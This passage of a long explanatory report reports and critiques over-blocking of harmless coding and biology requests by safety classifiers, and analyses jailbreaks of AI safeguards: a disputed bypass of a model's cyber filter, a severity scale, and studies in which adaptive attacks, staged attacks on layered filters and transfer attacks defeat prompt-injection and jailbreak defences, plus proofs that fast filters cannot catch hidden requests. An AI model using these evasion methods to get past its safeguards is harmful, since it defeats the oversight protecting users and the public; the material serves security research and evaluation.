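The margin also affects what counts as a jailbreak. A user who rewords a harmless request so that its score falls from 45 to 39 has bypassed the filter without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific behaviour that the classifiers are meant to block, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them. A larger margin should make harmful jailbreaks rarer, but minor ones more common because the filter blocks more harmless requests.

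Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks of Fable reported by 30 June were minor. That is reasonable for the flaw-finding, which weaker models could also do. The exploit demonstration is harder to call minor, because Anthropic itself lists writing exploits as high-risk. Anthropic would presumably answer that an exploit even Haiku 4.5 can write gives an attacker nothing new.

### Whether the bypass justified withdrawal

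David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said on X that a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found the jailbreak. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would not have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to Anthropic disputed this account in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, saying that officials had presented no details and that the company never refused to fix anything.

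Officials also had a reason to treat Fable differently from other models that people jailbreak every week. One told Axios that no other model surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a hole in Fable's filter is more serious than the same hole in another model's filter because the model behind it is more capable. Nobody knew on that Friday how far the technique would reach.

Anthropic objected on the evening of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It said that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak and that the order gave no specifics. It argued that every safeguard in the industry is open to narrow jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. The company accepts that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent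 process set out in law. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

Luta Security raises a different objection, that defenders lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws while attackers could still use foreign and open models that the order did not cover. Nolan also quotes Ben Murphy, a policy researcher, who warned that the order could make companies less open with the government about their models.

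On the published evidence, what the Amazon researchers obtained did not justify a recall, because other models provided it freely. The case for a short pause is stronger, because a technique may be able to do more than a demonstration shows, and Anthropic and the government took about two weeks to review the evidence. But uncertainty about Fable's filter doesn't explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which approved partners were already using with fewer filters. Concern about Chinese access to Mythos might explain it. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that officials had this concern, though it was unclear how they had learned of any such access. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had never raised the matter with the company.

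### A scale for the next dispute

Part of the trouble was that the two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

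- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the same technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that a trusted reporter has kept confidential gets 0.

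Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise it if the sum seems too low for the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0.

In one of Anthropic's hypothetical examples, a jailbreak leads a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If the model had found it that month, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been well above zero and the assessors would have gone on to the other axes. The breadth score would have been 0 if the technique worked on nothing else, and discoverability would have depended on who knew about it. Even if the total were low, assessors could have raised the level, because Anthropic lists a novel critical flaw in widely deployed software as a reason to do so. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so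 the capability gain is zero and the same behaviour by the same model is rated CJS-0.

At the other end of the scale, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the example of a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rates this example CJS-4.

The Amazon bypass would probably be rated CJS-0 based on Anthropic's own findings, however easy it was to use. That rating depends entirely on a comparison with other models, which takes time to run, so the scale could not have settled the argument by the end of the afternoon on 12 June. A jailbreak's score can also fall as other models improve, because a jailbreak that gives a criminal serious help scores zero if several unguarded models already give the same help. This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a falling score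 doesn't mean that the world has become safer.

### The repair and its cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in the Amazon report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The announcement does not give the number of trials, and even one success in 100 attempts would help an attacker who can keep trying. The figure also applies only to the technique Amazon reported, and an attacker who knows about the patch will try something else.

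Blocked requests still go to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Even with Opus's own safeguards, the patch can't have reduced the danger much for the tasks in the Amazon paper. It reduces the danger more if the same technique would have worked on harder code, where Fable can do things that Opus cannot.

Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order, so it had no obvious reason to flatter the company. But Anthropic reported this assessment without any test results, and the praise for the old safeguards seems inconsistent with the decision to withdraw the model.

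The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many more. Coding requests are so common that even a small rise in the rate would mean many more harmless requests are flagged.

Moussouris had predicted in June that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that any attempt would weaken the model for defence. Anthropic blocked it, but she was right about the side effect. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She would keep some guardrails and remove those most likely to obstruct defenders.

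### Loosening the biology filter

Anthropic's next major patch went in the opposite direction. Anthropic had launched Fable with almost all biology blocked because its tests showed that the model could give a malicious user significant help unavailable elsewhere. The alternative was to delay the whole model's release for weeks or months while researchers refined the filter.

Biology is hard to filter for the same reason as cybersecurity. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. A careful attacker can present a dangerous task as this kind of research.

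The 7 August patch cut switches to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. It mostly helped healthcare professionals and people asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Fable still passed virology, toxicology and molecular design requests to Opus 5, so professional biologists could not rely on it. Anthropic has also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life science professionals access to some Claude models with looser biology safeguards.

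The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter fires. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no number for the harmful requests that it now misses. The published results therefore show most of what users gained from the patch, but not how much it weakened security. For the June patch, Anthropic measured the blocking but not the burden on users.

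### How a code fix differs

To repair the £500 payment limit from the earlier example, which did not cover euros, a programmer adds a line that converts each amount to pounds before the comparison. A reviewer can read that line and see that payments in pounds are handled as before. The reviewer can also predict the main side effect: a €700 payment, which used to go through unchecked, now needs approval.

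With a classifier, reviewers can compare the old and new constitutions and look through the added training examples, but they can't read the change in the weights. Retraining can shift the score of any request, even one unrelated to the reported bypass. Anthropic could foresee that a stricter cyber filter would block more harmless code, but it had to run the classifier to find out which code and how much.

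Both kinds of patch allow regression testing, in which developers rerun a collection of old cases after every change. For code, a reader can often work out how untested cases will be handled, and a proof can cover all of them. For a classifier, the tests support only a statistical conclusion. If a new version blocks none of 3,000 harmless requests drawn at random from real traffic, its developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate of false positives is below 0.1%. No such estimate is available for attacks, because attackers don't choose their requests at random. In December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), relaying an article in IEEE Spectrum, reported a security researcher's claim that a bypass Anthropic had marked as resolved still worked on Claude. The report does not link the claim to Fable 5.

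The advantage of code shrinks as programs grow, because a one-line fix in a large, tangled program can also break something nobody thought to check. A hand-written text rule would not have solved the problem Amazon exposed, because an attacker and a defender can send Fable the same file with the same words, and a rule based only on the request cannot distinguish the two people.

A rule about who is asking can sometimes help prevent harm. Anthropic plans to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable until it has better ways to limit access to trustworthy users, and Glasswing already limits access this way. Staff can read a list of approved organisations, correct it, and know exactly whom the correction affects. But the check doesn't stop an attacker who has stolen an approved account.

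## Published defences and layered filters tested by adaptive attackers

Anthropic offered prizes to outsiders, who spent thousands of hours attacking its classifiers. Most published defences for language models were tested less rigorously. Their designers ran them against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a general-purpose attack program with a small budget, and reported how few attempts succeeded. These tests measure how well a defence handles attacks that people have already tried, but not how well it handles an adaptive attacker.

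### The lesson from image classifiers

Around 2013, image-recognition researchers found that a tiny change to a picture could make a neural network mistake one object for another. They called such pictures adversarial examples. A typical test let the attacker change the brightness of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255. Many defences passed their designers' tests and then failed against attackers who adapted. In 2017, for example, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten published methods for detecting adversarial examples. Rando, Zhang and colleagues write in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that the image problem, though small and precisely defined, remains largely unsolved after a decade of work. They expect language models to be even harder to protect, because an attacker can write any text and nobody has a formal definition of a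 harmful answer.

### Twelve defences and the rates first claimed

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied this lesson to language models. They took twelve published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and attacked each with the method they thought most likely to work. Success rates rose above 90% for most of the twelve. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and their paper was on the programme of USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference.

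The study covered attackers with three levels of access. Some had the model's weights and could follow every internal calculation, some saw the model's output and the probabilities behind it, and some saw only the final text. More than 500 people also joined an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. Contestants could see what the AI agent did after each attempt, but they did not know whether a defence was running.

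The study tested two of the defences with jailbreaks and ten with prompt injection. Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles tasks such as email, calendars and travel bookings. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the instruction the attacker had planted.

Some of the defences add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but an automated search that adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence, RPO, uses wording that its designers optimised against known jailbreaks. Adaptive attacks succeeded against it in 96% to 98% of cases.

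Other designers train the model itself on examples of attacks. Attacks on MetaSecAlign had a reported success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, and the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Circuit Breakers failed on every request in a standard set of harmful requests, and StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried. Training image classifiers against a fixed set of attacks had likewise given little protection against new ones. Only training in which the attacks kept adapting gave meaningful protection.

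Two defences rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while it reads the incoming text, and treats the text as suspicious if the model fails to repeat the key. Its designers had reported almost no misses, but the adaptive attack got past it every time. MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions. The adaptive attack beat MELON in 76% of cases without knowing how it worked and in 95% when it was designed with that knowledge, so keeping the design secret helped only a little.

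### What the filters stopped and what they cost

The remaining four defences are filters that try to detect planted instructions. PromptGuard, PIGuard and a detector from the company Protect AI are small classifiers that their makers trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. Model Armor is a proprietary Google product. Nasr and colleagues tried each filter with several underlying models. These are the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

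| Filter | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard looked perfect in the fixed test. Under adaptive attack it still gave the most protection of the four filters, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as it did without a filter. PromptGuard barely interfered with the agent's work but did little to stop the attacker. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the stronger filters would keep their advantage if tuned to an acceptable rate of false positives.

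The choice of underlying model mattered as much as the choice of filter. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini with no filter succeeded in 75% of cases, a lower rate than for Gemini with three of the four filters. Adding PromptGuard to GPT-5 Mini left the rate at 75%, while PIGuard reduced it to 49%. The rates come from about 80 test cases with one search each, so differences of a few points mean little. The query counts exclude searches that failed after 800 queries, which makes the attacker look slightly more efficient than it was.

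Together, the contestants beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% and the best individual in 75%. Success per submission was much lower. In one scenario, 11.1% of submissions worked against an undefended version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.4% worked when MELON was running. At those rates, an attacker would need about 9 submissions on average without the defence and 250 with it. That would be a useful delay, but the contest is a poor way to measure it because contestants' skill and effort varied so much. That variation is probably also why, in another scenario, people succeeded more often with PromptGuard running than without it.

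Small guard models can also be inconsistent without a sophisticated attacker. In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that five of nine such models reversed some of their verdicts on malicious prompts whose content had not changed. *Poly-Guard* (2025) reports large differences in accuracy between types of harm.

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth using, because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. The twelve defences did not include Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, so the results don't show how the strongest proprietary guard would have performed. The researchers also left out defences such as CaMeL, which limit an agent's actions with ordinary code, because the attack was certain to fail in most of their scenarios.

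### How much effort to assume

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence worked, not how much computation it took to break. This follows a convention in computer security, dating back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 work on military ciphers, of assuming that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources. Modern encryption also depends on limits to the attacker's computing power, but the margin is too large for any existing technology to close. A defence that fails after a day's work on a cluster of graphics processors has no such margin. An attacker can also share a finished attack, so the next person to use it may not need to repeat the search.

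The usual reply is that real attackers face costs and bans. Rando and colleagues acknowledge the view that complex systems may be secure enough even if each protection works only some of the time. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search against Anthropic's classifiers supports this view. The search used 660,000 queries, which would require 33,000 accounts if the operator closed each one after 20 queries.

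The same rule would do much less against the searches in the twelve-defence study. The median successful search against PIGuard took 46 queries, which would require three accounts under that rule. Bans are even weaker against prompt injection, because an attacker can practise on a private copy of a downloadable filter and send the victim only the finished text. However, the search also received the filter's confidence score after each try, which a hosted service can withhold. Costs and bans are therefore a reasonable defence for a company that hosts its own private filters and watches for repeated attempts, but a poor one for someone who installs a public filter in front of an email assistant.

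### A layered pipeline attacked in stages

Large developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI use several layers of safeguards. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) built an open version of such a system to study how it fails. An input classifier checks the request, the model Qwen3-14B answers it, and an output classifier checks the answer. A request succeeds only if it gets past both classifiers and the model's own refusals.

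The team made the test easy for the defender by setting the classifiers to refuse 15% of harmless queries, which would be unacceptable in most products. Of the several guard models they tried, the best was Gemma 2, a general-purpose Google model given only instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model specifically to be a guard.

The pipeline that used Gemma 2 for both classifiers did very well on ordinary tests. The strongest known attack the team tried failed on every request in ClearHarm, even with 40 attempts at each. ClearHarm is a set of requests whose answers could cause severe harm. The pipelines built from existing guard models did much worse, and most were easier to beat on ClearHarm than on milder requests.

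The team then attacked the components one at a time and combined the results. The best of four versions of this staged attack succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm requests, counting only answers that a judge model gave the highest score for harmfulness. The attack took 507 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $1,500 if an hour costs $3. The classifiers still gave some protection, since the attack did worse than an ordinary jailbreak does on the same model without them. This was partly because the material needed to get past the classifiers made the answers less relevant.

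Layered filters multiply an attacker's work only if the attacker can't tell which one blocked a request. Suppose two classifiers each let through one attempt in 1,000, independently. An attacker who must beat both at once, and learns only whether the whole attempt worked, needs about a million attempts on average. If the system reveals which classifier blocked the request, the attacker can beat the first, keep that solution and then work on the second, which takes about 2,000 attempts in total.

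McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise developers to make every refusal look the same, whether it comes from a classifier or the model itself. They also suggest running each request through all the checks even after one has flagged it, because a quick refusal shows that an early check was responsible. When they wrote, Claude Opus 4's refusals showed which component had blocked a query, and attackers could work it out for GPT-5. The team reports finding vulnerabilities in both systems by attacking their components separately.

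This advice also disadvantages honest users. Claude Fable 5.2 users get a notice when a classifier switches them to another model. The notice helps users who trigger a false alarm, but it also lets an attacker learn that the classifier, not the model, stopped the request.

Hiding the information doesn't fully prevent attacks either. In a second experiment, the team developed an attack on a substitute pipeline under their control, then used it on the original. It succeeded on 33% of requests and took only 15 hours of computing. It needed no more than 40 queries per request to the real target, so monitoring would be less likely to catch it. The 33% somewhat overstates what an attacker could achieve, because the team saved time by testing candidates on the target's individual components. The team also expects this version to fail against classifiers that check an answer while the model is writing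 it, as Anthropic's do. To make such transfers harder, they recommend that developers keep their guard models private, avoid releasing closely related models, and train the guard models on private data.

### The arithmetic of layers

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for defence in depth because no single safety technique is reliable enough. It compares AI with nuclear power, where operators need monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. An additional layer helps less if it fails on the same inputs as the other layers.

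Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, the second filter misses a tenth of what the first one misses, so 1% gets through both. If the same requests beat both filters, the second adds nothing and 10% still gets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula that covers everything in between:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

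Here p₁ and p₂ are the two filters' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if two equally good filters miss exactly the same requests. For two filters that each miss 10%, the formula simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 5.5%, compared with 1% if the misses were independent.

The error from assuming that filters fail independently grows with the number of layers. If each filter misses one harmful request in ten, five independent filters would let through one in 100,000, but five that all miss the same requests would let through one in ten. A developer who tests each filter separately can't tell these two cases apart.

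### Whether guards fail on the same inputs

The most direct measurement comes from Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Yang collected 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as running a command on a server, including 560 that a guard ought to block. The guards were four chat models acting as judges and a layer of 174 hand-written rules, each of which looks for a pattern in the text of the action. Two of the pairs show the contrast:

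| Pair of guards | Misses alone | Expected together if independent | Observed together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two Claude models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one Claude model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Both judges missed the same 29 of the 560 dangerous actions, compared with about 6 expected if their misses were independent, a correlation of about 0.43. Choosing judges from different companies didn't clearly help. The rules were slightly less accurate than the second judge, but they worked much better in combination with the first because they missed different actions.

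Accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much a guard would add to the others. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the rule layer, that layer's miss rate fell by a fifth. But the new rules caught nothing extra when combined with any group of three judges, because the judges had already caught the same actions.

These results favour combining hand-written rules with learned guards, but they have important limits. The rules and all three main sets of test actions come from Yang's own project. The rules missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in the set dominated by cloud services and similar systems, which the standard rules didn't cover. On a test set from another team, the failures of the rules and the judges overlapped considerably more. Yang states that the study did not establish that the two fail independently, and nobody in it tried to beat the guards. An attacker who has read the rules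 can look for a dangerous action that matches none of them.

Hand-written programs can also share failures. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that people had written independently from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult parts. The paper also cites a newer study of code from twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Yang's rules probably complemented the judges because matching patterns is so different from reading for meaning. Two sets of rules written by similar programmers might overlap in their failures as much as two judges do.

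### An attack on the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed included an attacker, which Yang's study did not. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 whose own refusals are weak. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes that read the model's activations, and a filter for improbable text. With no safeguards, their main attack succeeded on 74% of harmful requests. The guard model alone cut this to 3%, and all seven safeguards together cut it to 2%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

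With the guard model in place, too few attacks succeeded to study, so the researchers removed it and attacked the other six safeguards as a stack. From separate tests of each safeguard, they would have predicted that attacks would succeed on 47% of requests. Attacks actually succeeded on 57%, compared with 65% against the best single safeguard of the six. The extra layers helped, but less than half as much as the separate tests had suggested. One reason is that some safeguards change the prompt or the model's behaviour, so the next safeguard operates under different conditions than in its separate test.

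How well the guard model worked depended on the attack. The first attack got past it 3% of the time, while a different automated attack, with a thirtieth of the search budget, got past it 19% of the time. This second attack did much worse than the first against every other safeguard. The filter for improbable text varied even more, blocking every prompt from one type of attack and none from another. A developer who had tested with only one attack could have ranked the safeguards wrongly.

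The researchers also found that much of the overlap in failures came from the requests themselves, since Vicuna gave some harmful answers easily and others hardly ever, whichever safeguard was running. Adjusting for this difficulty removed 71% of the correlation between safeguards other than the guard model on Vicuna, but only 34% on the more cautious Llama 2. Yang found a similar effect among the judges but could not determine its size, with estimates ranging from 32% to 62%. Two guards can therefore fail together because some cases are hard for both, even if they share no design flaw. The models tested were small and old, and request difficulty may matter more or less in current commercial systems.

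Adding safeguards increased false positives much more than it increased protection. Vicuna refused 8% of a set of harmless requests by itself, 26% with the guard model, and 83% with all seven safeguards. The 83% included 23 requests out of 100 that no single safeguard had caused it to refuse. On a second set of 400 harmless requests, Vicuna with all seven safeguards answered two.

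## A proof that some harmful requests cannot be filtered

A better filter might stop the attacks described so far, but in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some models, no fast input filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof rests on a cryptographic assumption that nobody has proved but most cryptographers trust. The final version was published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*.

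### The filter and the model

The theorem concerns a filter that reads each prompt and either rejects it or passes it to the model. The filter's developers may train it on any data and send the model unlimited test prompts, but they can't see the model's weights.

The filter must also run much faster than the model, as most guards do. Ball and colleagues contrast Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has about 12 billion weights, with the much larger models that such guards protect.

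A filter could stop every attack by rejecting everything, so the theorem applies only to filters that accept ordinary prompts. In the proof, a program that generates harmless prompts represents ordinary users. Its prompts must vary widely, as real people's questions do.

By the theorem, for any such generator there is a model and a way of producing attack prompts that make the model give harmful answers. No filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these attack prompts from the generator's harmless prompts.

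### Time-lock puzzles

The cryptographic assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only after a set amount of computation. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the idea in 1996 as a way to send messages that can't be read until a later time.

The puzzle uses repeated squaring. The solver starts with a number, squares it, divides by a fixed number n, keeps the remainder and repeats. If the starting number is 2, n is 77 and the puzzle requires ten squarings, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16, which is the solution. Each step needs the result of the previous one, so a thousand computers are no faster than one.

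The person who made the puzzle has a shortcut, because she chose n by multiplying two prime numbers, 7 and 11. For a starting number r and t squarings, the solution is

r^(2^t) mod n = r^(2^t mod (p − 1)(q − 1)) mod n

where p and q are the primes and "mod" means the remainder after division. Here (p − 1)(q − 1) is 6 × 10 = 60. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 1,024, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, and 2^4 is 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody else can work them out from n. The maker can therefore lock a message in moments that will take others hours to open.

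Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own. Cryptographers believe they have none because decades of work have not produced one, although a large quantum computer would break this puzzle. Other time-lock puzzles rest on problems that may resist quantum computers, but Ball and colleagues proved their theorem only for repeated squaring. Assumptions like these can fail. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed a new discovery affecting encryption algorithms now in use, but declined to name the algorithms. If someone found a shortcut for repeated squaring, this proof would no longer hold, but that wouldn't make any filter reliable.

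### Why the filter cannot tell the prompts apart

The proof hides a harmful request inside an ordinary-looking prompt:

1. The attacker makes a time-lock puzzle and uses its solution as the key to encrypt a harmful request.
2. She turns the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of bits that a fast program can't distinguish from coin flips.
3. A text generator normally uses random bits to choose among likely words. The attacker runs the harmless generator with her string in place of the random bits, and gets a normal-looking prompt, such as a request for a poem.
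4. The model in the proof works backwards from the words to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. When a prompt hides nothing, the decryption almost always fails and the model answers the prompt as written.

Suppose a fast filter could tell these prompts from harmless ones. The two kinds differ only in where the bits came from, so the filter could also tell a puzzle from coin flips without taking the time needed to solve it. The proof assumes this is impossible. At best, a fast filter does slightly better than guessing, and its advantage shrinks as the puzzle's numbers get larger. If it accepts nearly all harmless prompts, it must also accept nearly all of the attacker's.

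### How far the theorem reaches

The proof uses a very strange model, which Ball and colleagues make by adding a component to an ordinary model that looks for hidden puzzles and solves them. Gluch, who co-wrote the paper, taught the theorem at MIT. In the notes, *Lecture 18* (2026), Gluch, Marinov and Fitzgerald state that the theorem doesn't show that an arbitrary deployed model can be jailbroken. Quanta Magazine's headline, *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), is therefore too broad.

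The theorem matters most to people who must filter a model they cannot inspect, such as regulators. They need a filter that works on whatever model the developer has built, which might contain a hidden puzzle-solver, and the theorem shows that no fast input filter can guarantee this. Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to models' weights.

They also argue that contrived weaknesses often become real ones. Their example is a flaw in Ethereum contracts (programs that control digital money) that experts had considered only theoretical until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes an obvious objection to earlier proofs of this kind, that ordinary training won't produce advanced cryptography by accident. The objection applies here too, but a developer could still build the hidden component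 on purpose.

The theorem also applies only when the filter has much less computing power than the model. If the model takes t steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model took a million steps, the theorem would cover filters that took fewer than about a thousand steps, but not a filter that took 100,000, a tenth as many as the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that developers must put at least as many resources into safety as into capability, which is a stronger claim than their theorem proves.

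The theorem applies to filters that read only the prompt. The model in the proof gives its harmful answer in plain text, so a second filter that reads the answer might still catch it.

Ball and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, an older and smaller guard, missed 34% of them as written and between 66% and 88% when the researchers disguised them. This is evidence that the guard was weak, but it doesn't test the theorem. The guard's input also contained each request in readable form, so a lack of computing power can't explain the extra misses.

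### Ways round the limit

A filter with as much computing power as the model could solve the puzzle too, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. But running it would roughly double the computation needed for each answer, whereas Anthropic estimates that its probe-based filter adds about 1%. Gluch and colleagues also argue that a filter this capable would need safeguards of its own, and that if its developers could trust it, they might as well use it in place of the model. Even a very powerful filter fails if the attacker and the model share a secret key, although this requires the model's builder to cooperate with the attacker.

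Another option is to look inside the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) points out that outside guards have no access to the model's internal states. A probe like Anthropic's reads those states, so it could benefit from the model's own decoding of the request. The theorem neither rules out such probes nor shows that they work. A builder who can hide a puzzle-solver in a model may also be able to hide its activity from a probe.

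A filter might also rewrite every prompt to try to scramble any hidden message. Ball and colleagues show that this fails too if the attacker and the model share a key and watermarks (hidden marks in text) can survive the filter's rewriting. They acknowledge that no known watermark survives every possible edit.

The theorem applies to hand-written filters as well as learned ones, because it assumes a limit on how long the filter runs but nothing about how people made it. It covers a list of banned phrases or a thousand lines of careful code just as it covers a neural network. Hand-written filters usually run faster than learned ones, so they fall further within that limit.

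However, a hand-written rule can avoid the theorem's limit by allowing far fewer inputs. Suppose a bank's chatbot accepts only 50 fixed questions, which customers choose from a menu. Each choice carries less than six bits of information, far too little to hide a puzzle. The bank could check all 50 answers in advance, but the product would be closer to a list of frequently asked questions than to a chatbot.

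### Filtering the answers

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which read both the prompt and the answer. This time the filter may run for longer than the model. The theorem again assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, and also that harm can be very hard to recognise. In the proof, a "harmfulness measure" determines whether an answer is harmful. This measure represents what eventually happens in the world, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it.

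The model now hides a puzzle in its answer. Making the puzzle is quick, but solving it would take longer than any practical filter can run, so the filter can't distinguish the answer from a safe one. The harmfulness measure has far more time, so it can solve the puzzle and classify the answer as harmful.

This result is further from everyday filtering than the first, because Ball and colleagues construct both the model and the measure of harm. They note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. For example, a filter can read a plainly written recipe for a poison as easily as the recipient can. The theorem is more relevant when an answer's effects are hard to foresee, as with a business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of client. It is also more relevant when the recipient can spend more computing power on an answer than the filter can,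 for example by running a computer all night on an answer that the filter may have had one second to judge.

### Judging what a program will do

An earlier argument, in *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), reaches a similar conclusion without cryptography. It distinguishes rules about the form of a text, such as whether it contains a listed word, from rules about its meaning, such as whether it explains how to commit tax fraud. Language models also write programs, and what matters about a program is what it does when it runs. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

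No filter can correctly decide, for every program, whether it would ever delete the user's files. If such a filter existed, somebody could write a program that runs the filter on its own code and then does the opposite of what the filter predicts. The program would delete the files if the filter classified it as safe, and do nothing if the filter classified it as dangerous. The filter would be wrong either way, whether it was a neural network or a set of hand-written rules.

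Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example that doesn't refer to itself. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if no such number exists. This is Goldbach's conjecture, which was still unproven when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Running the program for a million steps revealed nothing wrong, but that doesn't prove it safe.

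Chatbots stop at a maximum length and computers have finite memory, so Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A filter that has to judge only the first hour of a program's behaviour can run the program for an hour and watch. But Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must still spend nearly that long on some programs.

We also can't infer from undecidability how often a filter will be wrong. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that if a model can produce any text and the rule is undecidable, every filter misjudges infinitely many outputs. They stress that this sets no minimum for the average error, because ordinary users might almost never produce the outputs that the filter misjudges, although attackers look for them. A filter can enforce a list of banned phrases perfectly, but the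 list may cover very little of the harm that worries people.

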